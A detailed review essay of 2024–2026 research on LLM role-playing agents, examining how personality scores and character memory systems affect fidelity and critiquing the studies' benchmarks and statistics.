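*Capturing Minds, Not Just Words* (Ran, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used questions from psychological scales to create training data for small role-playing models. Ran and colleagues argue that existing agents portray a character's knowledge and tone well but not the character's mind. Scale questions are useful because each is meant to bring out a trait, whereas many ordinary scenes bring out none. They report that the trained models improved on both general and personality-related evaluations. The general result is probably more informative, because personality interviews also take their questions from scales, so this training could amount to coaching for the test.

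*Orca* (Huang, 2024) starts from real users instead. A language model infers a user's Big Five scores from their social media posts, then invents a profile, a background story and private thoughts to match, and open models are trained on the result. Peng and Chen object that traits inferred from such posts agree rather poorly with standard test results.

*PsyMem* (Cheng, Qin and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed profile. It scores each character on 26 indicators rather than using the either-or choices of the MBTI. The indicators are the Big Five traits, ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, six social and leadership styles, and five ways of handling conflict. The profile also includes a little text about the character's place in society.

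Cheng and colleagues took 38,962 conversations from 539 novels and fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, in two stages. In the first stage, the model sees the profile, the conversation so far and the latest line, and learns to produce the character's reply from the novel. In the second, the input also includes retrieved memories of the character's past, with some irrelevant ones mixed in as noise. The second stage adds general assistant dialogues too, rewritten so that each speaker has a psychological profile, to stop the model from losing its general abilities. The quantity that training minimises is

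L = 20 × L_role + L_general

where L_role is the error on dialogue from the novels and L_general is the error on the rewritten assistant dialogues. Neither term measures traits. The model has to work out for itself how the numbers in a profile relate to the way the character talks.

For the test, the researchers chose 50 characters from novels published after June 2024, which the models were unlikely to have seen. GPT-4o read the agents' dialogues and rated each indicator from 1 to 5. The fidelity score for a group of indicators is

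fidelity = 1 − √(average of (rating − reference)²) / 4

where 4 is the largest possible difference on a five-point scale. Training raised Qwen's score for personality from 77.4% to 80.4%. Working backwards through the formula, the typical error fell from about 0.90 points to 0.78, or roughly an eighth of a point. Llama improved on personality, values and social style but got worse at handling conflict as the character would, from 76.0% to 74.5%. About two-thirds of Llama's gain in overall fidelity came from the memory score, which is part of the same average.

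It is not clear that the 26 numbers caused any of this. Cheng and colleagues tested versions without the memory training and with ordinary assistant dialogues, but none with a plain text profile in place of the numbers. The models may have improved simply by training on thousands of conversations from novels. CoSER's 70-billion-parameter model, whose training data contains no trait scores, reached 82.3% for overall fidelity, against 82.6% for the PsyMem version of Qwen, which is a tenth of its size. Memory training slightly lowered the Qwen version's results on traits, from 81.0% to 80.4% on personality and from 82.1% to 80.8% on social style.

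Cheng and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's ratings with human ones. They describe the comparison as covering all 26 indicators, but they publish only one cosine similarity for each of the four groups: 0.98 for personality, 0.96 for values and 0.97 for each of the other two. The published results therefore don't show which indicators people and GPT-4o disagree about.

These similarities are also much weaker evidence than they look, because cosine similarity tends to be high when every rating is positive. Suppose a person rates five traits as 4, 2, 4, 2 and 3. A model that answers 3 every time has a similarity of 0.96 with that person. A model that reverses the ratings, answering 2, 4, 2, 4 and 3, still has a similarity of 0.84.

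### Hiding the name and adding a type

A model can infer a lot about personality from a famous name, so it is hard to isolate the effect of a personality score when the prompt says "Harry Potter". Peng and Chen therefore replaced the character's name with a placeholder throughout the prompt. They restored the name in the replies before scoring so that the evaluator knew which character the agent was playing. They did not replace other characters' names, and they acknowledge that a model can probably still identify an anonymous character whose friends are Ron and Hermione.

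The anonymous agents then received an MBTI type based on a self-report, an interview or fan votes. The main test was CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark whose reward model scores replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the character consistency scores. The columns for agents with types cover only the 43 of 77 characters that have fan votes, so they need a separate baseline.

| Model | Name shown | Name hidden | Name hidden, 43 characters | With self-report type | With interview type | With fan-vote type |
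|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 | 2.801 | 2.975 | 2.960 | 2.875 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 | 3.254 | 3.282 | 3.262 | 3.289 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 | 2.898 | 2.887 | 2.884 | 2.887 |

The abstract of the paper states that anonymity degrades performance, but on this measure only GPT-4o lost a statistically significant amount.

The claim that personality information "consistently improves" role-playing has the same problem. All three types helped GPT-4o significantly. Gemini's gains were at most 0.035 and not significant, and Llama did slightly worse with every type. Llama improved slightly, but not significantly, on the benchmark's other two dimensions, conversational ability and attractiveness.

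GPT-4o's improvement is also narrower than the average suggests. Character consistency is the mean of five scores, and with the self-report type they changed as follows:

- exposure of knowledge: +0.071
- accuracy of knowledge: −0.101
- avoidance of invented knowledge: +0.018
- behaviour: +0.796
- manner of speaking: +0.085

Behaviour, which in CharacterEval covers the gestures and actions that accompany a character's lines, accounts for 92% of the total. The variety of GPT-4o's expression also rose, from 2.020 to 2.938, while its empathy score fell from 3.286 to 3.092. One of the paper's examples suggests a possible explanation. When Professor McGonagall asks Malfoy about his behaviour in a flying lesson, the anonymous agent just answers, while the agent given the INTJ type first scoffs and crosses his arms. The gestures make the reply livelier, but many other characters could make them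 too.

The three sources also differed more than Peng and Chen's summary suggests. Fan votes raised GPT-4o's consistency by only 0.074, less than half the gain from its self-reported type. Fans know the characters, but the anonymous agent derived its type from a profile already in its prompt, so the type added no new information. The larger gain from the self-reported type probably came from drawing the model's attention to personality rather than from giving it accurate information about the character.

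On a second benchmark, RoleAgentBench, GPT-4o-mini acted as judge and compared pairs of replies, one written with personality information and one without. Peng and Chen ran 12 such comparisons for each model, covering two tasks, three sources, and both MBTI types and Big Five scores. The version with personality information won more often than it lost in 11 comparisons for Gemini, 10 for GPT-4o and 8 for Llama. Most of Llama's pairs were ties. The judge's instructions favoured a distinctive speaking style ("the more distinctive the better"), so an agent could win merely by becoming more theatrical.

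As a check, two psychology graduate students who knew the Harry Potter series well compared Gemini's replies for five characters and preferred the versions with personality information. Their agreement was only fair to moderate, with a kappa of 0.42 on one task and 0.31 on the other.

Big Five scores also seemed to help, but only nine CharacterEval characters had them and none of the gains in consistency was significant. Peng and Chen suspect that MBTI types work better because people discuss them often online, which would give models more examples linking types to behaviour. The comparison can't confirm this, because one group had nine characters and the other had 43.

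### Turning traits up and down

A personality type has only two settings for each dimension. Cho and Cheong (2025), in *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, wanted finer control. Their method, Big5-Scaler, describes what a high score on each trait means and then states the agent's own score. In one example, two agents discuss animals. Alex, who scores 0 out of 10 for openness and 1 for agreeableness, complains that dogs are a hassle and make noise. Brian, who scores 8 on both traits, talks about joy and companionship.

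The researchers set one trait to different levels between 0 and 90 out of 100, kept the others at 50, and had the agent fill in a questionnaire each time. The correlation between the assigned and measured scores was above 0.85 in most cases. Most of the exceptions came from Llama 3 8B. With the shortest prompt, its measured openness on one questionnaire tended to fall as the assigned score rose, with a correlation of −0.24.

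A high correlation only means that the scores move together. An agent whose extraversion rises from 45 to 55 as the prompt goes from 0 to 90 could have a correlation of 1. Cho and Cheong therefore also gave agents random scores on all five traits and measured the error in points out of 100. Their best combination, the model Phi-4 with a short prompt and scores out of 10, had an error of about 21. An agent that scored 50 on every trait regardless of its prompt would have an error of about 30 if the random scores were evenly spread. Llama 3 8B had errors between 30 and 33, so prompting it with scores was of little use when all five traits varied at once.

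Neuroticism was difficult to raise in an older model, Alpaca 7B. When the short prompt set a single trait to the maximum, neuroticism reached only 2.7 out of 5, below the 3.0 the model scored with no personality prompt, while each of the other four traits reached at least 4.0. Cho and Cheong blame safety training, which discourages models from expressing anxiety or anger. Safety training may be part of the reason, but neuroticism followed the assigned score closely in all three newer models.

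The conversations showed much less of the assigned personality than the questionnaires did. Three LLM judges read dialogues between two agents and decided which agent had more of a given trait, or whether they were equal. They were right in 35% to 47% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing. Agents built from personality scores therefore show the familiar gap between a model's questionnaire answers and its behavior. The judges may have missed subtle differences, but users could miss them too.

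Copying real people was harder still. Seventeen graduate students took a 120-item personality test, and the researchers built an agent from each student's scores. The agents' scores differed from the students' by about 1.8 points, apparently on a five-point scale, compared with 2.0 for random scores. On that scale, an agent that scored 3 on everything could be off by at most 2 points and would usually be much closer.

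Results may be better with stronger models. In *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4 the Big Five profiles of real people and found that its answers had superior internal consistency, meaning that it gave matching answers to items about the same trait. This is a sign that GPT-4 can control its questionnaire answers, but it could also be a sign of caricature, because real people answer less consistently.

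### Human ratings of PsyAgent

Most of these experiments rely on a questionnaire or a model's judgement. *PsyAgent* (Meng and Chen, 2026) also uses human judgements. The system combines a Big Five profile, an invented biography that includes education, family background and cultural tastes, and descriptions of how the person acts in eight settings, such as work, family and romance. Meng and Chen also fine-tuned small models on text generated from these profiles.

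For the human study, Meng and Chen took 30 personas from an existing benchmark and ran each through three scripted conversations, about a tight deadline at work, a conflict in a relationship and a personal setback. Three raters read each pair of conversations, one with PsyAgent and one with the original persona text, without knowing which was which. On a seven-point scale, PsyAgent raised trait fidelity from 4.35 to 4.83 in the work conversation, 4.10 to 4.78 in the relationship conversation and 4.25 to 4.92 in the setback conversation. Ratings for persona consistency rose more, from 4.07 to 4.91 on average. The raters agreed moderately well.

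This is the best evidence in this group of studies that people notice a difference, but it does not show that trait scores caused it. PsyAgent replaced the whole persona text with a card that contained the biography and the settings as well as the trait scores. Meng and Chen describe this text as the only difference between the two versions, but they also list a fine-tuned component that only the PsyAgent version had. Any of these could have impressed the raters.

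The automatic results are much less encouraging. Meng and Chen assigned agents random Big Five profiles, gave them a questionnaire, and scored them by subtracting their average error in percentile points from 100. PsyAgent raised the score of Llama 3.2 1B from 50.1 to 61.8, but it raised the 3B model's score only from 71.3 to 72.2. The targets for each trait were 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, all equally likely. An agent that scored 50 on every trait, whatever its assigned profile, would be off by 50, 30, 10, 10, 30 and 50 points, an average of 30, so it would score 70. With PsyAgent, the 3B model is barely above that and the 1B model is well below it.

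PsyAgent also did not beat Character-LLM, an older system that had no trait scores. On the nine characters from the *Character-LLM* paper, a model judge gave PsyAgent 5.14 out of 7 for acting and Character-LLM 5.19, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Which parts of a profile fail

If trait scores have so little effect on some models, the weakness may be in another part of the profile. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 211 characters, 109 from well-known films and series and 102 newly invented. Each profile covered the same 28 fields, including extraversion, goals and morality. Five open models played the characters in interviews and in CoSER's group scenes. GPT-4o scored the interviews from 1 to 5 and the group scenes out of 100.

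A character's fame made little difference to the scores. The gap in interviews was never more than 0.07 points, and in the group scenes the invented characters scored slightly higher, though the difference was significant for only one model. Rewriting the structured profile as continuous prose also made little difference. The result for fame seems to conflict with Peng and Chen's finding that GPT-4o did worse when they hid the names. But Jun and colleagues used different models, and their profiles were long, around 550 to 620 words, which leaves less for a name to add. They note that familiarity may still matter when the profile is thin.

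In all five models, immoral characters scored much lower, by 0.20 to 0.35 points in interviews and 5.9 to 9.2 points in group scenes. To check whether something other than morality explained the gap, the researchers rewrote profiles to reverse the characters' morality. Turning good characters bad lowered scores by up to 22 points in group scenes, while turning bad characters good raised them by up to 3.5. Reversing only a character's motivations, or just the goal or morality field within them, had about half the effect of rewriting the whole profile.

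Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kinds of replies that people like, appears to be part of the reason models play immoral characters less faithfully than moral ones. Jun and colleagues compared OLMo 3.1 32B before and after this training. Fidelity to moral characters rose slightly, from 15.9 to 16.7, but fidelity to immoral ones fell from 13.4 to 7.0.

As more immoral characters joined a scene, performance fell most steeply when the immoral content was in the profile's goals and morality, and stayed fairly stable when it was in the personality traits. A model can therefore play a disagreeable introvert fairly well but struggles to portray a villain's motives. Big Five scores describe the traits, which models already portray reasonably well. PsyMem's ten values are closer to goals and morality, although a model given scores for values may still avoid acting on them.

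Jun and colleagues' own remedy works while the model is writing. Before each word, the model scores every candidate twice, once with the full profile and once with a version that leaves out the immoral fields. The final score is

final = full + (full − cleaned)

so words that the immoral fields make more likely get an extra push. This raised the fidelity of immoral characters from 6.4 to 14.4 for Qwen3-8B and from 15.8 to 24.4 for Mistral Small, with little change for moral ones. The share of lines that a safety filter flagged also went up, but stayed below 0.7%.

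GPT-4o could be biased toward nicer characters, which would produce the same gap. However, villains' fidelity scores rose when the remedy made them more villainous, which is some evidence against this explanation.

### What a wrong score would show

Testing whether a score makes a character more faithful requires giving some agents the wrong score. If Malfoy improves as much with the type of a warm, spontaneous extravert as with INTJ, the benefit comes from mentioning personality, not from the correct type. Peng and Chen report no such test. They also report no test in which agents received the explanation of the MBTI without a type, although the baseline agents never saw that paragraph-long explanation.

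Meng and Chen gave PsyAgent agents someone else's biography of nearly the same length. The score for matching the target profile dropped from 72.2 to 55.7, about as low as with no biography. This shows that the content of the text mattered. However, they didn't test the effect of the trait scores, which stayed the same, and they measured the result with a questionnaire. The same model scored 71.3 without PsyAgent, so the fine-tuned version may have learned to depend on a biography that fits.

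Big5-Scaler varied the scores themselves, and the model's questionnaire answers usually changed to match. This shows that a score changes what a model produces, which is useful to someone inventing a character, because the chosen scores are part of who that character is. It is weaker evidence that scores help a model portray Malfoy faithfully, because his personality was settled in the books and an agent would follow the wrong scores just as readily as the right ones.

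## Experiments with character memory

A profile can tell a model that Jean Valjean, the hero of *Les Misérables*, is honest, but it has no room for everything that happens to him in the novel. Character memory lets the program look up past events when they matter, as ChatHaruhi did with scenes from scripts and novels. This technique, memory-augmented prompting, has five steps:

1. A program splits the source text into chunks, such as paragraphs or scenes.
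2. It stores each chunk with a list of numbers from an embedding model, or with an index of its words.
3. It forms a query from the current situation. In the simplest systems, the query is just the user's last message.
4. It compares the query with the stored chunks and retrieves the few that match best.
5. It puts those chunks in the prompt beside the profile and the conversation, and the model writes the reply.

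Small choices at each step affect the result. In Amadeus, Park and colleagues make each chunk as long as the longest paragraph in the character's document and overlap neighbouring chunks by half, so that less context is lost at the boundaries. They also attach to each chunk the headings it falls under, so a passage about Tanjiro Kamado, the hero of the comic *Demon Slayer*, keeps its heading about his family's death even if the text below it never mentions the death.

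Retrieval works well when the text contains the answer. On 450 questions about 15 characters, GPT-4.1 got 49.56% right with no retrieval and 91.33% with ordinary retrieval. Amadeus reached 92.67%, six more correct answers than ordinary retrieval.

Retrieval works less well when nothing in the text answers the question directly, because a search always returns the closest chunks, even when none of them is relevant. One test question was whether Tanjiro feels comfortable approaching someone he is interested in. Ordinary retrieval found a passage about his favourite food, in which he pretends to be indifferent but his nostrils flare, and the agent told the user about his flaring nostrils.

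### Finding the episodes behind a decision

In *Character is Destiny*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether memory helps an agent make the same decisions as its character. Their dataset, LIFECHOICE, has 1,462 decisions from 388 novels, each with four options. In one, a court is about to convict a man mistaken for Valjean, while the real Valjean is a respected mayor under another name. The model chooses whether Valjean keeps silent, persuades the man to run away, confesses, or looks for a legal loophole. In the novel, he confesses.

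GPT-4 wrote the questions from character descriptions, chapter summaries and analyses by the literary experts of SuperSummary, a study-guide website. Ten students then rated the questions, and the researchers dropped the weak ones. The story before a decision was usually longer than 100,000 tokens, which was too long for many models of the time. Most of the tests therefore used a description of up to 5,000 tokens, retrieved passages, or both.

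CHARMAP, the researchers' own method, changes how the program forms the query. In their example, Jaime Lannister, a knight from *Game of Thrones*, is asked what he will do about an invading army of the dead. A search for that question would probably return passages about armies and the dead. With CHARMAP, the model is first given the question and Jaime's description and prompted to identify which parts of the description could influence his choice. The model picks out his conversations with another knight, Brienne, which make him question his loyalties, and his sister's broken promise to help fight the dead.

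Those episodes then become the query. The search finds a passage in which Brienne speaks of a promise to Jaime and the sword he named Oathkeeper, and another about the kind of knight he had hoped to be as a boy. Neither mentions the invasion, but both help to explain why he would ride north to fight. The model receives these passages with the description and chooses an option. (The invasion comes from the television series, not the published novels, so this is probably an illustration rather than an actual test question.)

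The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the character's original decision. Guessing would give 25%.

| What GPT-4 received | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Passages from a keyword search | 26.08% |
| Passages from an embedding search | 35.66% |
| Best description by GPT-3.5 | 47.02% |
| Description by a literary expert | 55.17% |
| Expert description and embedding search | 62.92% |
| CHARMAP | 67.95% |
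| CHARMAP and the character's motive | 96.87% |

GPT-4 saw the same scenarios and options in every condition, so its near-chance score in the keyword condition suggests that it could not find the right answer from the wording alone or by remembering the novel. Xu and colleagues had replaced names and places with placeholders to make the novels harder to recognise. But they did not report a test with no profile, and irrelevant passages may have distracted the model.

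Searching for passages by meaning instead of by shared words added almost 10 points, but passages alone still did much worse than an expert's description alone. A character's important decisions usually depend on years of experience, which a summary can cover better than a handful of scenes.

The expert descriptions were also 8 points better than GPT-3.5's. Hindsight may explain part of this gap. The researchers cut each description off at the decision, but the experts had read the whole book before they started writing. The sample description of Jack Lee, a lawyer in the novel *A Calamity of Souls*, mentions in its opening paragraph that he changes during the story. A reader who knows this can guess that he will take the dangerous case.

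Adding passages to the expert description raised the score by nearly 8 points, so the passages contain something that the description leaves out. CHARMAP added another 5 points with the same description and the same store of text, which is good evidence that its way of forming the query helps. All six models improved with CHARMAP, by between 4.3 and 6.8 points.

Descriptions and passages help with different decisions. When a decision came from the character's values, models scored 55.93% with a description alone and 33.86% with passages alone. For decisions driven by intrigue and betrayal, passages were slightly better, at 53.86% against 48.75%. CHARMAP helped most with puzzles and secrets, where it raised the score from 40.88% to 55.11%. The clues to a secret are often scattered across chapters, and a question about the secret may share few words with them.

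GPT-4's score of 96.87% with the motive supplied is best seen as a check that the questions fit their answer key. The sample motive for Valjean explicitly includes his decision to turn himself in, so choosing the matching option takes only reading comprehension. The score therefore does not show that GPT-4 can make nearly any decision once it knows why the character acts.

### How much a profile leaves out

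Three students answered questions about six novels they had never heard of. They scored 92.01% after reading the full text up to the decision, 74.78% with the CHARMAP profile, and 66.82% with the description and passages joined together. The readers were equally capable in each condition, so the 17-point drop from the full text to the CHARMAP profile comes from information that the profile lacks. A model given the same profile could not recover that information by reasoning better.

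GPT-4 scored 68.10% in this test with the CHARMAP profile, nearly 7 points below the students. With three to five characters per novel, the test had only 18 to 30 decisions, so this gap amounts to one or two decisions and is weak evidence that people reason better from a profile than GPT-4 does. The drop from the full text is about three to five decisions, which is more convincing but still comes from a small sample.

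Later models have done much better on LIFECHOICE. CoSER reports 93.47% for its 70-billion-parameter model, slightly above the students' score with the full text. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better decisions, because the model was trained on dialogue from hundreds of popular books. If these include some of the test novels, it may have trained on the scenes in which the characters decide. Xu and colleagues tried to leave very popular novels out of LIFECHOICE, which should limit the overlap, but their sample question comes from *Les Misérables*. A score on only the novels outside CoSER's training set would show how well the model does without this overlap.

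*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* reports scores from May 2026 of 87% for GPT-5.4, 60% for the smaller GPT-5-nano and 67% for Qwen3-8B, an open model. Training with numerical rewards raised the Qwen model's score to 69%, and adding written criticism of its answers raised it to 80%. These models may have received the stories in a different form from those of 2024, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The gap between models was wider in 2026, though. The six models that used CHARMAP in 2024 were all within 7 points of one another, and Xu and colleagues concluded that the profile mattered more than the model. In the 2026 test, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-nano were 27 points apart.

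### Retrieving traits, reactions and interpretations

CHARMAP improves the search for passages, while other systems, such as Amadeus, change what the agent gets from them. Amadeus goes down the ranked list of chunks and asks a language model whether each one reveals something about the character that bears on the question. For example, a user might ask Megumin, a young wizard from a comic fantasy series, whether she keeps her room tidy. Her document may never mention her room, but a scene that shows how careful she is would still help. Amadeus then extracts her beliefs and psychological traits from the chosen chunks and adds them to the prompt.

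Park and colleagues added these parts one at a time to find the source of the system's 20-point gain in matching MBTI letters. Better splitting added 3.3 points, choosing revealing chunks added 6.7, and extracting traits added 10. Half of the gain therefore came from giving the model the traits that the passages imply. The test questions were about personality, so they favour a system that supplies traits. The same system barely improved answers about facts.

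In *From Memory to Behavior*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) store a character's reactions. They imitated six financial influencers on a Taiwanese investor forum, whose replies to followers are short and seldom need facts. Their system, SIBPersona, extracts triplets from old replies. Each triplet consists of a situation such as hostility, an internal state such as anger, and a behaviour such as a defensive rebuff. For each new comment, the system retrieves three triplets, three facts and three notes on speaking style.

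This scored higher with an LLM judge than retrieving old comments and replies unchanged. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the average score across five of the influencers rose from 72.43 to 75.84 out of 100 for reactions and from 57.05 to 61.09 for style. Human raters scored the two methods almost equally, at 3.68 and 3.67 out of 5. Peng and colleagues noticed that ordinary retrieval often copied an old reply even when it did not fit the new comment, and they suspect that their human study was too small to show the advantage of avoiding this. If so, the advantage must be fairly small.

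The most ambitious of these systems stores the character's own interpretation of events. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Facts to Insights*, start from the idea that people remember what an event meant to them as well as what happened. In their example, a counsellor knows that Ms. Zhang missed choir because of tuberculosis treatment and that her neighbours have been avoiding her. When asked why she no longer joins community activities, one agent with only these facts in memory suggested that she might still be recovering, but the intended answer is that she fears the stigma of the disease.

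The DualMem system reads a long conversation in chunks. For each chunk, a small model writes down the facts, then interprets them together with earlier memories from the character's point of view. Each interpretation keeps links to the facts behind it, and the system retrieves both together. To test the system, its developers used DeepSeek-V3.2 to create RoleMemo, a dataset of 2,052 invented characters and 20,244 questions. The important facts appear only in passing, in conversations mostly about something else.

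DualMem retrieved 73% of the reference interpretations, compared with 41% for the best of eight other memory systems. The others were designed to store facts, so this gap is hardly surprising. Reply quality differed much less. GPT-5.1 rated DualMem's replies 4.16 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.94 to 4.01 for the other systems and 3.76 for an agent with no memory.

Most of that lead came from training. DualMem's small model was trained on RoleMemo questions of the same kinds as those in the test, but about different characters. The other systems used much larger models without this training. An untrained DualMem scored only 4.02. Adding an instruction to write interpretations raised one of the other systems from 3.98 to 4.07, so writing interpretations helps somewhat even without training. GPT-5.1, which scored the answers, also supplied the training reward, and it was instructed to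 look for the key interpretation in the answer. However, its scores were similar to those of two human annotators.

Storing interpretations has a risk that storing facts does not, because a poorly supported interpretation can influence every later conversation. One character, a restorer of old manuscripts, noticed by chance that an account book had deteriorated, and on another occasion handled some koi before buying them. From these two events, which have little in common, DualMem generated the conclusion that he likes to learn through direct physical contact. The conclusion is linked to the original facts, so someone can at least check it.

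### Limiting memory to what a character knows

A search through a whole novel can return facts that a character never learned. In *A Study in Scarlet*, at Baker Street, Sherlock Holmes deduces that a messenger served in the military. Inspector Lestrade is not there, so an agent playing him should not confirm the deduction, even though it is true.

*Staying in Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ReverieMem, a system that stores every fact with a list of the characters who know it. A character can know a fact by taking part in or observing an event, by belonging to an organisation that shares the fact, or because it is common knowledge in the story's world. A language model assigned the lists, and the researchers corrected them against the novels. The agent playing a character also has first-person summaries of the scenes that character attended and examples of how the character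 speaks in different situations.

To test this, the researchers wrote 4,386 multiple-choice questions about eight novels. In 2,442 of them the character could know the answer, and in 1,944 the right response was to decline. Their overall score is

KBF = (n₁ + n₂) / (n₁ / recall + n₂ / refusal)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions of each kind, recall is the accuracy on questions the character can answer, and refusal is the accuracy on the rest. This is a weighted harmonic mean, which stays low if either accuracy is low. All the agents in the table used GPT-5-mini.

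| Agent | Recall | Refusal | KBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile without retrieval | 36.4% | 38.2% | 37.2% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 63.8% | 10.0% | 18.9% |
| ReverieMem | 68.1% | 81.2% | 73.3% |
| ReverieMem without the limits on knowledge | 55.0% | 49.8% | 52.6% |
| ReverieMem with random limits | 30.5% | 77.2% | 41.6% |

Ordinary retrieval made the agents better informed but much worse at admitting ignorance. A model nearly always used a relevant passage when its prompt contained one. This can also cause point-in-time errors, in which a character knows something too early. Random limits, which hid arbitrary facts, kept refusals high but cut recall by more than half, so the content of the lists matters.

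ReverieMem's refusal score is less impressive than it seems, because the lists of who knows what that filter its memory also determine the correct answers. The character is supposed to refuse questions about facts the lists mark as off-limits, and ReverieMem is blocked from retrieving those same facts. The other systems had no such lists. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can stay within a character's knowledge when given a good record of it. Producing that record for a new novel would still take a lot of checking by people who have read it.

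### Four ways to misuse a memory

An agent can also have the right information in its prompt and fail to use it. In *Memory-Driven Role-Playing*, Wang, You and colleagues (2026) developed MREval, a test to find out where this happens. It measures four abilities, each with two scores from 1 to 10. The second ability, which they call both "recalling" and "selecting", is choosing relevant material from the prompt, since there is no external store to search.

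They paired the test with MRPrompt, a way of writing profiles. It divides the profile into a summary, core traits and typical situations, and gives each situation phrases that might trigger it and the behaviour that should follow. The prompt then instructs the model to establish the character's identity, pick the relevant situation, stay within what the character knows, and reply. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

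| Ability | How MREval tests it | Ordinary profile | MRPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Hide the character's name and see whether the reply stays faithful | 8.07 | 8.43 |
| Recalling | Reverse or remove the relevant part of the profile and see whether the reply changes as it should | 8.42 | 8.44 |
| Bounding | Ask about something outside the character's knowledge, such as a later plot event | 7.84 | 7.85 |
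| Enacting | Judge whether the reply is coherent and sounds human | 7.45 | 7.76 |

In these results, almost all of the improvement from MRPrompt was in anchoring and enacting, which were also the abilities that improved most in Qwen3-4B and GLM-4-9B. This contradicts the researchers' conclusion that MRPrompt helps most with recalling and bounding. A well-organised profile seems to help a model sound like the character more than it helps the model find the right memory or leave out the wrong one.

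They also point out that Qwen3-8B with MRPrompt averaged 8.12, slightly above the 8.08 of the much larger Qwen3-Max with an ordinary profile. These averages come from one run per model, with scores adjusted to match a single human rater, so a gap of 0.04 means very little. MRPrompt did not improve Qwen3-Max, which scored 8.07 with it. The weakest models gained most, with Llama 3.2 3B, for example, rising from 7.11 to 7.61.

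Replies that scored well on the first three abilities also tended to score well on enacting, with a correlation of 0.35. Wang and colleagues take this to confirm that better use of memory produces better replies. The correlation could equally arise because some questions are easier than others, or because the judge gives generally good replies high marks on everything.

### Separate memory or a longer prompt

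Many models can now read a whole novel at once, so one might ask why an agent needs a separate memory. Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches with the models of 2024. Claude 3.5 made 64.83% of the decisions correctly from the full text and 67.13% with CHARMAP. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the scores were 61.14% and 63.94%. (The paper's text names Claude 3 Sonnet and Kimi instead, so it is not certain which models produced these numbers.)

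CHARMAP's small lead may come from the literary expert's description in its prompt, so it does not show that retrieval is better than reading the full text. GPT-4 had scored 8 points higher with such a description than with an automatically generated one, and giving the same description to the models that read the full text might have closed the gap. Both models did better with the full text than with the expert description and ordinary retrieval combined, which suggests that poor retrieval hurts performance more than a long prompt does.

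The students' score of 92.01% is the best argument for long prompts, because it shows that the text contains nearly everything needed to predict the decisions. That includes hints a search might miss because their link to the question is not obvious. Models should recover more of those hints as they get better at using long texts, whereas a retrieval system has to select passages in advance.

Sending 150,000 tokens with every message is expensive, which is an argument for separate memory. Conversations with a companion can also grow too long for any prompt. When Zhang and colleagues lengthened their histories from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, DualMem's score fell only from 4.16 to 4.12, while the systems that stored only facts declined significantly. However, the study did not compare these systems with a model that read the entire history.

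A separate memory can also leave out scenes that a character did not witness. A model that reads the whole novel has to identify and ignore those scenes itself, and ReverieMem's refusal scores suggest that it is safer to keep them out of the prompt. A strong model with the full text is probably the better choice today for a single decision about a finished novel, but a memory store that can be filtered and inspected is more practical for a character who must keep secrets or who talks to the same user for months.

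### Choosing an option and holding a conversation

LIFECHOICE and ReverieMem's main test both use multiple-choice questions, which are easy to score but leave much of what an agent has to do untested. The Valjean question lists confession as an option, but in a conversation the agent would have to think of it and express Valjean's fear of losing his new life. An agent could also choose confession for a reason Valjean would never have and still be marked correct.

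The answer choices can also help the search. ReverieMem uses them along with the question to find relevant scenes, but a user's message comes with no such list. A question also always signals that something needs an answer, whereas in conversation an old friend's name may come up casually, and the agent has to notice that the character would remember him.

Scoring against a single correct answer is also a simplification. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that authors sometimes make characters act illogically for the sake of the plot. An agent that makes a more typical choice than the author did loses the point, even though a reader might find that choice entirely in character. Some of the errors students made even with the full text may be cases like this.

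*HEART-Bench* (2026) hides the character's description and trait scores, so the model has to choose a response using only remembered episodes. This is a stricter test of memory than LIFECHOICE with an expert description, but the model still selects from a list of responses.

Tang and colleagues also had their agents write stories, which GPT-4o compared in pairs. With four of the five models, ReverieMem beat a plain profile in more than half of the comparisons on every measure. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it won 80.9% of comparisons on writing quality but only 30.4% on character fidelity when the stories had no script. In another set of unscripted stories, the researchers removed one layer of ReverieMem's memory at a time. The full system won between 50.0% and 53.3% of the comparisons on character fidelity, so removing a layer made little difference to GPT-4o's judgments of fidelity.

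## Tests over story time and over long conversations

A role-playing agent can make errors related to the character's current point in the story or to the number of turns the conversation has lasted. These two kinds of error need different tests.

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PHASE-Tree*, illustrate change over story time with Chandler Bing from the television series *Friends*. Chandler starts out sarcastic and afraid of commitment, but by the later seasons he is a husband who trusts his partner. An agent that still treats commitment as a joke in a marriage scene sounds like Chandler but portrays him as he was earlier in the story. *PHASE-Tree* calls this stale-state failure.

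*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model losing its character over a long conversation, which is known as persona drift. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, played the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt through 102 rounds of interview questions. When the researchers then asked what kind of drug crack is, the model answered that it was programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant. Nothing in Lestat's story explained the change.

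### Knowing something too early

Point-in-time errors include traits from the wrong stage of the story and knowledge that comes too early. TimeChara, a 2024 benchmark by Jaewoo Ahn and colleagues, tests knowledge with 10,895 open-ended questions about story events, mostly generated by language models. For example, Harry Potter in his first year should know nothing about his part in the Triwizard Tournament three years later. *ARCANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes TimeChara as a test for factual errors, meaning mismatches between what a character knows and what they should know at that moment.

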